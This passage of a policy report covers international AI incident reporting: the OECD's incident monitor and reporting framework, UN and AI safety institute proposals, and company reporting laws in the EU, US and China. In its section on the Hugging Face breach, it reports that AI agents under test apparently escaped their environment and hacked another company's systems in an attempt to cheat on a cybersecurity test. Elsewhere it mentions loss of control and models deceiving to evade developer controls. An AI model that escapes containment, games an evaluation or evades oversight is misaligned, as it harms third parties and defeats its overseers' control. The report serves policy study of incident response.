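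The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 18,579 incidents and hazards in late October 2026, up from about 14,030 in March, an increase of roughly 21 a day. Some of the growth may come from older events, which the OECD has been reclassifying with the new method. For comparison, the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* showed an incident numbered 1697 in September.

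Part of this difference arises because the monitor's models apply the definitions loosely. In March 2026 the monitor recorded the alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to China as an AI incident and a Russian proposal to restrict foreign chatbots as a hazard. A record about China combined deepfake scams with companies' use of AI to prevent fraud, and the model's explanation for the label "incident" cited the harm that AI had prevented. In October the monitor classed Ukrainian drone strikes on Russian data centres as an AI incident, although the AI was among the things damaged. It also classed a Goldman Sachs forecast of job losses as a hazard.

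The total is therefore closer to a count of worrying news stories about AI than to a count of failures. The OECD seems to have recognised this. In March it described the tool as an automated monitor of incidents and hazards from public sources, but by September it called the tool an "automated media discourse monitor", which suits the data better. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, for instance, sorts the records into 14 themes and tracks how press attention shifts between them, which does not require every label to be right.

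The OECD's account of its current method gives no error rates, so figures are available only for the method it used before November 2024. According to OECD's *Event Registry data*, the older model was tested on 245 incidents and 94 deliberately difficult examples that were not incidents. It found 90% of the incidents, and 89% of the examples it flagged were real incidents. It assigned the right type of harm only 57% of the time. In real use, false alarms probably made up more than 11% of what it flagged, because incidents are much rarer in the daily news than in the test. The OECD estimates that only about one AI event in a hundred becomes an incident or hazard.

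### The common reporting framework

A news monitor can record only what journalists know, so the OECD developed a standard form for people with direct knowledge of an incident to fill in. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, started with 88 criteria from four sources: the AI Incident Database, the monitor, an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems and an OECD portal on product recalls. They kept ten that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 others to fill gaps. The OECD published the resulting 29 criteria in February 2025.

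| Group | Criteria | What the form asks for | Mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 9 | Title, description, how the AI was involved, who is reporting, supporting material, date, country, name and version of the system, developer or deployer | The first five |
| Harm details | 4 | Severity, type of harm, amount of harm, any unintended or wrongful use | Severity and type |
| People and planet | 3 | Those affected, effects on human rights, relevant OECD principles | None |
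| Economic context | 4 | Industry, business function, critical infrastructure, breadth of deployment | None |
| Data and input | 1 | Any link to the training data | None |
| AI model | 3 | Any link to the model, usage rights, interaction between AI systems | None |
| Task and output | 2 | The system's task and its highest level of autonomy | None |
| Other | 3 | Action taken, steps to reproduce the incident, anything else | None |

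Anyone may report an incident, including officials, the developer's employees, users, victims and outside researchers, but they must state their connection to it. Perset and colleagues intend the form for both voluntary and compulsory schemes, and a national authority can make more of the criteria mandatory.

The date, the country, the AI system and its developer are all optional. This makes sense for a form open to the public, because a victim may not know which model a company was using. But it would be a poor basis for warning another government, which would ask for these details first. The 1986 nuclear convention makes such details compulsory.

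The question about how the AI was involved has a similar limitation. The person reporting can tick one or more of six options:

- direct cause
- contributing factor
- failure to act
- overreliance or intentional misuse
- human error
- failure to comply with the law

Reporters can also choose "other" and explain, but there is no "unknown" option and no way to attach a level of confidence. On the morning after the grid failure, an honest engineer in country A would have to choose "other" and write that nobody knew yet. A less careful engineer might tick "intentional misuse", which would make a suspicion of sabotage look like a finding.

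Adoption of the framework is voluntary, though Perset and colleagues encouraged national authorities to test it. The clearest use so far is in the monitor, where language models fill in some of the criteria from news articles. The European Commission also referred to the framework in September 2025, when it published draft guidance on reporting serious incidents and said that it sought alignment with the OECD's work. Neither example involves a national authority using the framework to collect reports. When the OECD launched the monitor, it hoped the monitor would eventually pool standardised reports from around the world. In early December 2026 the OECD was still developing the process for people to submit them.

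### The Hugging Face breach in the monitor

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* dates the intrusion to about 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible.

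The monitor's first record, OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), is dated 20 July. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) followed a day later. Nobody had submitted a form for either, but their contents can be compared with the framework's main criteria.

| Criterion | Record of 20 July | Record of 21 July |
|---|---|---|
| How the AI was involved | Malfunction or misuse | Malfunction during internal testing |
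| System and developer | An unnamed autonomous agent | OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Severity | Incident | Incident |
| Type of harm | Economic or property, reputational | Economic or property, reputational |
| Those affected | Business | Business |
| Critical infrastructure | No mention | Disrupted |
| Description of the damage | Access to internal data and credentials | Breach, but no theft of customer data |
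| Action taken | Hugging Face contained the breach and was investigating | Both companies strengthened their safeguards |
| Link to training data, steps to reproduce | None given | None given |

The record of 21 July names the company whose models were involved, the company they broke into and the models' aim, which was to cheat on a cybersecurity test. It omits what instructions the models had, how they got out, when OpenAI noticed and which logs the two companies had kept, all of which an investigator would need to know. A language model also classified Hugging Face's servers as critical infrastructure, without a human check. That label could matter a great deal in a dispute between governments.

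The developer was unknown in the 20 July record and known in the next day's, because OpenAI had come forward. If the developer had been a company in a rival country and had stayed silent, the entry might not have changed for months.

Coverage continued for weeks, and at least ten records dated from 20 July to 6 September concern the breach. They do not fit together well. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), dated 28 July, mentions the removal of data, while the record of 21 July ruled out theft of customer data. Both statements could be true, but the summaries do not show which data left the platform. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), dated 31 July, describes breaches at other companies but states that no agents left OpenAI's network. The summary in OECD's *Autonomous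 AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) combines several companies' incidents in wording that could suggest models from Meta and Anthropic also attacked Hugging Face.

The AI Incident Database has a single main entry for the breach, with a named editor and 12 reports. The reports include statements from both companies and a technical reconstruction that outside researchers published in September. The editor's notes give a dated sequence of events and mark some of the agents' attempted actions as unconfirmed. The entry describes OpenAI's role as "alleged" even though OpenAI had admitted it. This entry is much better for working out what happened than the monitor's ten records. However, it depends on people having time to write it, and the editor also relied on what others had published.

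### The limits of the monitor as fact-finding

The OECD does not verify the articles behind the monitor's records and warns users not to treat the records as its official views. It cannot demand logs from a company, interview an engineer or rerun a model. Ezell and colleagues found that neither the monitor nor the other public databases systematically record the information needed to identify the causes of incidents. Perset and colleagues did not design the framework to identify causes either. They suggest that policymakers may need further guidelines to get information about causes from those with privileged access.

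Because the monitor depends on the press, it also records incidents only after someone has made them public. The Hugging Face record appeared four days after the company's disclosure and nine days after the intrusion. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research organisation GovAI, observes that the public learned of recent agent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, victims and government evaluators. Military near misses like the one with the cargo ship are even less likely to become public.

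Some countries' incidents are probably more visible in the monitor than others'. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared 12,924 English-language news articles from North America, China, India and the Middle East and found that North American coverage leaned towards caution about AI. A monitor built on such coverage could show more American than Chinese failures even if both countries had the same number. In September 2026 the monitor's language filter offered Arabic, English, French and German but not Chinese, although the monitor contains records of events in China.

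The monitor could do some harm in a crisis, because the news reports it draws on contain accusations as well as facts. In October 2026 security companies' AI models found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. A record dated 21 October classed the event as an incident and stated that state-backed hackers, notably from China, had used AI tools in attacks. Another, dated 22 October, classed it as a hazard because nobody had reported a breach. Both were on the OECD's website at the same time, so officials could have cited the first as evidence against China or the second as reassurance.

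After the Mumbai blackout of 2020, the monitor would presumably have picked up one minister's statement about sabotage as readily as another's statement blaming human error. It currently writes a summary when it adds a record, so a later correction might appear only as a new entry. Every language model it uses comes from OpenAI, an American company, so Chinese officials would have reason to object if those models were used to decide whether an American system had caused an incident in China.

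### What a common vocabulary could add

China does not belong to the OECD or to the Global Partnership on AI, the intergovernmental group that approved the reporting framework in December 2024. The partnership's members include some non-OECD countries, such as India and Brazil. Perset and colleagues thank contributors from both countries but list nobody from a Chinese institution. China had no vote on the definitions and has no obligation to use them.

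China could still use the OECD's definitions without joining the organisation. Little in the four kinds of harm is specific to rich democracies, except perhaps the category on human rights. Chinese and American officials could keep the categories for health, infrastructure and property and leave out human rights, which they would argue about.

Agreeing on terms in advance would save officials time in an emergency. "Incident" can be translated into Chinese as *shijian* (event) or *shigu* (accident), and the wrong choice could sound like an admission or an evasion. If both sides had already agreed on a term for a malfunction whose link to the harm was unknown, B's government could use it in its first call to A. A would then know that B was reporting a danger but had not yet accepted responsibility for the blackout. The OECD's "serious hazard" is close to such a term.

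This benefit depends on the officials who would make and receive the call having used the terms before, ideally in exercises. It does not depend on the monitor or on anyone filling in the 29 criteria. The definitions also lack the duty to notify that makes the WHO's rules work as an alarm, so even an event the OECD classes as an AI disaster would not oblige anyone to make the call.

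## Incident proposals at the United Nations and among AI safety institutes, 2023 to 2026

China is not a member of the OECD, but it is a member of the United Nations, where an expert group proposed a global system for AI incidents in December 2023. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks, could also host such a system. Unlike any UN body, they can examine a model themselves, but China was not among the members when the institutes formed a network in 2024.

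### The sixth function in the UN's interim report

UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. Its members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and served in a personal capacity. Its interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), listed seven functions that an international system for AI should perform, ordered from soft to hard. The first was to study where the technology was heading, the sixth was to monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency response, and the last was compliance and accountability.

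The Advisory Body argued that the dangers of AI cross borders because AI tools can spread around the world almost instantly. Its examples included attacks on critical infrastructure, easier access to weapons of mass destruction, and AI escaping human control. It wanted a global capability to monitor and report such threats and respond to them quickly.

For monitoring, it suggested borrowing from central banks, which check individual banks and also watch for weaknesses that could bring down the whole financial system. An AI version would bring together national efforts to watch for system-wide weaknesses. For reporting, it pointed to the IAEA's practices on nuclear safety and security and to the WHO's disease surveillance. It did not choose between these models or specify who would report, to whom, how soon and about which events. For emergencies, it proposed that countries maintain a shared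 response capacity, including "off-switches and other stabilization measures".

These three tasks require very different things of a government. A state can easily keep a telephone line open, but a collectively maintained off-switch could let other countries interfere with its companies' products. A table in the interim report put the emergency capacity more than 36 months away. It gave the same estimate for a group of measures that included ways to share information while respecting commercial and national security secrets. Three years from December 2023 ends in December 2026, so neither is late by that timetable. But a list of contacts and a standard message would not have taken three years, and the Advisory Body did not schedule them separately.

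### What became of it in the 2024 recommendations

The final report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), replaced the seven functions with seven recommendations:

- an international scientific panel
- a policy dialogue among governments and other groups, twice a year
- an exchange for technical standards
- a network to build skills and capacity
- a global fund
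- a framework for training data
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat

None of them would create a reporting system or an emergency response capacity. The sixth function was reduced to one of the four purposes of the policy dialogue, in which governments would "share voluntarily" significant incidents that had "stretched or exceeded the capacity of State agencies to respond". The Advisory Body did not set thresholds for tracking and reporting incidents, the hardest part of the design, but suggested that workshops might discuss them.

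The grid failure example shows how little this would cover. If country A's agencies restored power the next morning without much difficulty, the event might not qualify even if people had died. Country B's company would hold most of the records, but B's agencies would have faced no emergency, so B might see nothing to share. A near miss would rarely qualify. If A decided to share the incident, it might have to wait up to six months for the next meeting, and by then B's company might have deleted its logs.

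The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI did not recommend creating an agency. It said its consultations had convinced it that nobody had yet made the case for one with powers of reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement, and that member states had little desire for an expensive new organisation. It also limited itself to what the UN could realistically achieve within a year.

This is a better argument against an enforcement agency than against a duty to notify. The nuclear notification convention created such a duty without a right to inspect. But governments already had the IAEA to receive notifications, with a staff and a membership that included both superpowers. AI had no equivalent body.

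The Advisory Body did describe what a future agency might do. It could receive and investigate reports of incidents or misuse, report on serious breaches, and coordinate emergency responses and remedies for harm. These powers go further than the interim report's sixth function, which did not mention investigation. Three developments might justify creating the agency:

- the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain
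- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state
- signs of "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people

The Advisory Body acknowledged that a response might come too late if governments waited for such a threat to emerge. In the meantime it wanted experts to keep watch and governments to share incidents through the policy dialogue. This is somewhat circular, because much of the evidence that a threshold had been crossed would come from incidents, and no state would have a duty to report them before the agency existed.

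It also noted limits to comparing AI with nuclear energy and aviation. Nuclear energy depends on specific materials and well-defined processes, while AI has a very wide range of uses and many private developers. General-purpose AI also lacks aviation's clear separation between civil and military uses. Both differences make investigation harder, but they matter less for a first call between governments, which only needs to describe what has happened.

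| Task | Interim report, December 2023 | Recommendations, September 2024 | Possible future agency | General Assembly resolution, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor risks | Global capability | Annual scientific report and special reports on new risks | Monitor systems that could threaten peace or rights | Annual scientific report and thematic briefs |
| Report incidents | Framework inspired by the IAEA and WHO | Voluntary sharing at a policy dialogue | Receive reports | No provision |
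| Investigate | No provision | No provision | Investigate reports | No provision |
| Respond to emergencies | Shared capacity, including off-switches | No provision | Coordinate responses | No provision |

### The mandates of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

UN member states acted on the first two recommendations. The General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), adopted without a vote on 26 August, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

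The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Panel assesses "existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It publishes one summary report a year, which must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it, and can add thematic briefs when it sees a need. It may consult outside experts informally, and its co-chairs can brief the General Assembly up to twice a year.

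The Dialogue is a meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups. The General Assembly decided that it would meet once a year, half as often as the Advisory Body had recommended. Each meeting lasts up to two days, and the location alternates between Geneva and New York. Two co-chairs write a summary of each session. The resolution lists seven topics, including safe and trustworthy AI, human rights, and transparency and human oversight, but incidents are not among them. It omits the line about sharing incidents voluntarily, and its closest provision is a general invitation to share "best practices and lessons learned".

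Neither the Dialogue nor the Panel has a mandate to receive incident reports or to investigate. A government could describe an incident at the Dialogue, and the Panel could discuss one in a thematic brief, as it did for a real incident in September 2026. But the Panel has no right to demand a company's logs, visit a site or question an engineer. The resolution asks the Secretary-General to support both bodies from existing resources, supplemented by voluntary contributions. This funding would not pay for a team on call.

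The resolution also limits both bodies to the non-military domain, which would matter in a crisis between rivals. The near miss with the Chinese cargo ship would fall outside their work. The grid failure might too, if B's armed forces had sabotaged the grid, but nobody could know that before an investigation.

### Incidents in the 2026 report and at the Geneva Dialogue

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its first assessment on 1 July 2026. The Panel treated incident reporting as one way to measure how AI systems behave after release, alongside data on how people use them and outcomes that users report. It noted that the European Union will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, and it mentioned the databases run by the OECD and MIT. It observed that expanding such databases would follow established practice in other high-consequence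 industries.

That is support for collecting incidents to learn from them, which is different from warning another government during a blackout. The Panel also described the OECD's monitor as an independent incident database but did not discuss its weaknesses.

The report also finds that AI developers know far more about their systems than anyone else, and that government experts mostly receive the test data developers choose to share. Developers of models that anyone can download may be unable to see how people use them, and so have no logs of an incident to hand over. According to the Panel, most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. In the example, country A might need outside help to understand B's records even if B supplied all of them.

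The report's treatment of election interference suggests how the Panel would write about a disputed event. It describes a presidential election that a court annulled because of digital interference. It names neither the candidate nor the platform, and identifies the country, Romania, only in a footnote. It notes that the platform disputed the findings and that the legal dispute continued, without taking a side. This caution suits a body whose members include two scientists from China, two from the United States and one from Russia. It would also make the Panel unlikely to say clearly that one government's account of an incident was wrong.

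The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries. The recurring themes were divides in access to AI, capacity and infrastructure; human rights; the protection of children; and international cooperation. According to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs saw views converging on similar themes, starting with AI's promise for development and the persistent gaps between countries.

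Incidents did come up around the meeting. A United Nations transcript from July records a speaker asking for "minimum practical compatibility" between countries in areas including terminology, testing and incident reporting, with each country introducing the measures at a pace that suited its institutions. FES's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes a separate expert discussion in Geneva, where researchers launched a comparison of eight jurisdictions, including the United States, China, the EU and India. They found convergence in areas including incident reporting. However, governments can converge on requiring companies to report incidents domestically without agreeing to share any information with each other.

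The consultations before the Dialogue suggest why incidents received little attention there. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Many of these governments have few AI developers to regulate and more immediate needs for electricity, computing power and trained staff. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The month before, leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies that does not include China, had discussed incident sharing at their summit in France.

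The Dialogue's second session is the last chance to add incidents under the present mandate. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, it will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, appointed in October 2026, must consult governments on priority areas for international AI governance, and could propose a common notification form or a list of national contacts. Tanner and colleagues point out that the Dialogue has no mandate to meet again after that, and the General Assembly will have to decide whether to continue it.

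### The network of AI safety institutes

In its interim report, the Advisory Body had also suggested that the new AI safety institutes form a network, mainly to avoid incompatible standards. Britain and the United States had announced the first two institutes the month before. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to cooperate, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco that November. Its initial members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

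The network's mission statement set four priorities:

- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI
- common practices for testing
- shared guidance, for example on how to interpret test results
- inclusion of countries at different levels of development

The members agreed to share some findings from testing models, which may reveal how a model could fail, but they did not agree to report incidents to each other when a model had failed.

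Their joint exercises followed these priorities. In the first, in 2024, institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its performance in several languages. A main purpose was to learn whether teams in different countries could run comparable tests. A second exercise covered ten languages, and a third, in 2025, tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks.

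These joint tests are useful preparation for an investigation. Investigators from two countries who want to rerun an incident need to agree on the version of the model, the tools it can use, the number of attempts and what counts as the same behaviour. Institutes that have settled these questions in a joint test would not have to settle them during a dispute. But nobody in the exercises had to decide at short notice what to tell a foreign government, or work with a company reluctant to share its logs, as they might in a crisis.

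In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name drops the word "safety" and describes the group's purpose more exactly. The change also moved the network further from operational work such as handling incidents. Earlier that year, the British institute had changed its name to the AI Security Institute, and the American one to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

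In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI still counted the network among several international venues that were each "thematic, partial and ad hoc". The Panel wanted more sustained processes and called a UN platform one promising option. Its interest in a UN platform is not surprising, since it is a UN body, but its description fits the network, which meets and tests periodically and has no common duty to respond to anything.

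### Proposals to give the network incident work

An essay on the OECD's website suggested adding a rapid response mechanism to the network. The idea is attractive because the institutes already employ people who understand advanced models and know their counterparts abroad. If B's company reported odd commands from its agents, B's institute could ask the right technical questions within hours and pass a short warning to A's institute, without either institute having to decide who was responsible.

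For this to work, each institute would need staff on call at night and authority to send a warning without a long round of approvals. It would also need a way to reach the operators of its own country's power grid, so that the warning gets to people who can act on it. Most institutes began as testing and research bodies, so these would be new duties.

A second difficulty is deciding what to include in the warning. The researcher Lara Thurnherr has categorized the information that institutes might share or withhold. In the grid example, A would need to know which model and version were involved, what the agents were doing, when it started and how to stop them. B could provide all this without releasing the model's weights or customers' prompts. Whether to describe the flaw is a harder decision, because the description could help A protect other systems, but A could also use it against B's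 companies or lose it to criminals. B might reasonably send instructions for disabling the agents first and explain the flaw after its company had fixed it.

Two American think tanks, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), considered how to structure the network and whether to include China. These questions are connected because admitting China to a single group where every member sees everything would probably make the others share less. If the network kept incident warnings separate from test results, China could take part only in the warnings. Warnings give a rival less to exploit, and they are most useful between countries that do not trust each other.

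### China's counterpart body

China announced its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It is more a coalition of existing institutions, such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, than a single agency with its own testers. At first, its main role was to represent China in international discussions of AI safety. It was not in the network when the other institutes chose their new name.

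CnAISDA could put foreign institutes in touch with Chinese researchers able to analyse an incident, but it would be a weaker choice for the first call. As a coalition, it has no obvious authority to make a Chinese company preserve its logs or to speak for the government at night, so its members would still have to pass the message to a ministry. American officials would want to know beforehand which ministry would receive it.

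China has also been building an organisation outside both the UN and the network. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Tanner and colleagues describe as part of an alternative set of institutions for AI governance. Chinese officials present it mainly as a way to cooperate on innovation. If it also handled incidents, governments could end up with one set of contacts for Chinese systems and another for American ones. That would work only if the two sets exchanged warnings.

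### Comparing the two routes

| | UN Panel and Dialogue | Network of institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Dialogue open to all UN members; Panel includes American and Chinese scientists | Nine countries and the European Commission at its founding, without China |
| Technical skill | 40 experts who assess existing research | Staff who test models, with large differences between members |
| Access to companies | No right to records | Mostly voluntary agreements with individual institutes |
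| Speed | Annual report and meeting, with briefs in between | Staff at work all year, but no common duty to warn |

The UN's broad membership is a clear advantage because an incident could begin in any country that uses AI. Small countries that depend on foreign models have a strong interest in being warned, and most of them have no AI safety institute. But as the KAL 007 case showed, a forum can include the accused state without obtaining its evidence.

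The institutes are stronger on access, though less so than their agreements with companies might suggest. Tanner and colleagues report that CAISI agreed in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, after earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. But investigators need records of what a model did in a particular case after release. The access also belongs to CAISI, not the network, so Japan's institute could not use it to examine an American model after an incident in Tokyo.

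It is also uncertain which American body would lead. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before releasing it. The order put the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency in charge, and gave CAISI's parent agency only a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues found it unclear whether the scheme would connect to CAISI's testing. A foreign institute that called CAISI about a dangerous model might reach people who understood the problem but had no authority to act on it. Beijing would have another reason to be careful about what it shared, because the National Security Agency conducts electronic espionage.

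Neither the UN nor the institutes offer a reporting deadline close to the WHO's 24 hours. The institutes could adopt one sooner, because a few of them could agree on contacts and a message format without a General Assembly vote. For an incident between the United States and China, CAISI would need an arrangement with a body that Beijing had authorised to answer, whether or not China joined the network. The UN could then offer the same format to countries without an institute, which would need someone to receive the warning and explain what it meant.

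## Company reporting laws and tests of when to alert other countries, 2024 to 2026

When the company in country B sees its agents sending odd commands to A's grid, B's government can warn A only if the company tells the government. The EU, California, New York and China have all adopted laws that require companies to report some incidents. The laws differ on what a company must report, how soon and to whom.

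### Reporting duties in the EU, the United States and China

The EU's 2024 AI Act has one reporting duty for providers of "high-risk" AI systems and another for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers of frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act is similar. China's cybersecurity incident rules apply to network operators in general, not specifically to AI.

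| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others | National regulator, or the EU's AI Office for some providers | Applies on paper since August 2026, but the rules defining "high-risk" do not apply yet |
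| EU AI Act, Article 55 (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | AI Office | In force |
| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority if the risk is imminent | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | California's definition | 72 hours | New office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
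| China, cybersecurity incident rules | Network incidents above a set level of damage | 1 hour for operators of critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others | Sector regulator and police, or provincial cyberspace authority | In force since November 2025 |

China's deadlines are by far the shortest. Its rules cover software faults as well as attacks, so a Chinese power company would have to report a serious network failure before it knew the cause. But the rules concern damage to networks, so a Chinese developer might not have to report a model that misbehaved only on a foreign customer's system.

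Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the first amendments to the EU's AI Act, which took effect on 27 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* lists the duty to report serious incidents as in force from 2 August 2026. That duty is limited to high-risk systems, however, and the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the act, which include some AI in power grids, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Until then, the reporting duty seems to cover few systems. Most systems already on the market by those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

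The grid agents might not count as high-risk even in 2028. AI used in electricity supply is high-risk only if it is a safety component, and the preamble to the amendments excludes systems that only optimise performance or automate a task. A provider could argue that balancing supply and demand is optimisation, even though several people died when the balancing went wrong.

If the agents did qualify, the EU AI Act's *Article 73* would give the company two days to report a "serious and irreversible" disruption of infrastructure. If the company considered a one-night blackout reversible, it could take up to ten days, the limit when people have died. It would have to report sooner if it suspected that its system had caused the deaths, and it could send an incomplete report first.

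Reporting under Article 73 also depends on where the harm occurs. If A were an EU member, B's company would report directly to A's regulator, without involving B's government. If B were in the EU and A outside it, the company would seem to have nobody to report to, because Article 73 names only the authorities of the member state where the incident occurred. The reporting duty for general-purpose models lacks this territorial wording but applies only to the largest models.

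California's definition depends on the cause of the harm. Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident
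- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Suppose B's company is Californian. It would have to report the deaths if its agents had escaped its control and caused them, but it might not have to if criminals had misused agents still under its control, because the death toll is too low to count as catastrophic. On the first night the company would not know which had happened. Only the deception clause covers an event in which nobody has yet come to harm. New York's legislature proposed a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, before it adopted California's definition.

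The EU has gone further than California in preserving evidence. Under Article 73, a provider must investigate at once, and must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. The 2026 amendments also allow the AI Office to inspect some companies' premises in the EU and order those companies to retain data. Such an order could save logs that a company would otherwise delete after 30 days. But these are enforcement powers that can lead to fines, so a company has less reason to be candid than in a no-blame investigation. Officials may use what they collect only for the purposes of the AI Act, which could make it hard to share with investigators from a rival country.

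Authorities may also be slow to pass on a company's report within its own country. National regulators in the EU must notify the European Commission immediately. When the AI Office receives the report instead, it must inform the member state where the provider is based, which may not be where the harm occurred. California's emergency office may pass reports to the federal government but does not have to. The US government may therefore be unable to warn China about a Californian model until that office decides to share a report. Neither law requires anyone to warn a foreign government outside the EU.

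### Twenty middle-power jurisdictions

Most countries have much less than this. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined economies that matter to AI governance but have no frontier developer. Their sample included the EU itself, Britain, Brazil, India and Japan, but not the United States or China. They read laws, official guidance, strategies and draft bills, and recorded missing rules as carefully as existing ones.

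Eight of the twenty had no duty to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany had only the duties under EU law, so ten in total had no duty of their own.

The rules in the other jurisdictions are mostly weak. Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions that require or recommend reporting, 19 of which state no consequence for failing to report. Only six of the 27 set a deadline in hours or days. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the study had a binding reporting duty in force for the company that develops the model. South Korea has a binding AI law, but the country's only provision on incident reporting is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies. Those guidelines cover incidents that may still happen, but no jurisdiction had a binding duty to report near misses.

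India's national AI guidelines propose an incident database with no threat of a penalty for reporting. This resembles the no-blame rule in aviation, though companies could choose not to report.

The study is a working paper, and it counts only rules aimed at general-purpose AI. A Canadian utility presumably still has to report a major blackout, so Canada's government would know that the power had failed. But the utility and the developer of its AI agents might have no duty to explain what the agents had done.

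### The eight criteria for alerting other countries

A government that receives a company's report must then decide whether to tell other countries. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose a test for this decision in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*. They collected 27 candidate factors from AI laws, incident databases and the practice of other industries, and kept eight. An official works through the eight in order and reaches one of three results. "Escalate" calls for an international response, "alert" means sharing information or offering help, and "discard" means taking no international action.

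1. Was AI a causal factor? If the official is fairly sure that it was not, the assessment ends. If the answer is unclear, the incident stays in while others look for evidence.
2. Is the AI system in scope? Some laws exclude military and national security uses. The criteria as written exclude nothing.
3. Has an immediate trigger occurred? Any of the three triggers described below leads to escalation.
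4. Is the incident part of a pattern? The official treats incidents with a common root cause as one cluster and adds up their harm. They must fall within about 30, 60 or 90 days of each other, depending on the type of cause.
5. Has severe harm occurred? The official rates each type of harm from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 for any type leads to escalation.
6. Does the spread of harm require other countries to act? Confirmed harm in two or more countries leads to escalation. So does harm still spreading across borders, if it is irreversible or if stopping it needs action abroad. Other harm that is spreading across borders leads to an alert.
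7. Does irreversible harm have consequences abroad? If so, the result is escalation, even when the incident itself is over.
8. Was it a near miss? An alert follows if the harm would have rated 4 or 5 and the same failure could plausibly affect AI systems elsewhere.

Gomez and colleagues considered including intent in the test but decided against it. Officials can rarely establish intent on the first day, and the WHO's rules also apply to outbreaks whether or not they were deliberate. Leaving intent out is probably the design's most useful choice for rival countries, because it separates alerting others to an incident from deciding who caused it.

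The immediate triggers do not require confirmed harm:

- an AI system has given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- someone has stolen the weights of a model that could significantly help people to misuse it, and nobody has confirmed that the theft is contained
- the developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct or shut down an AI system or network of agents

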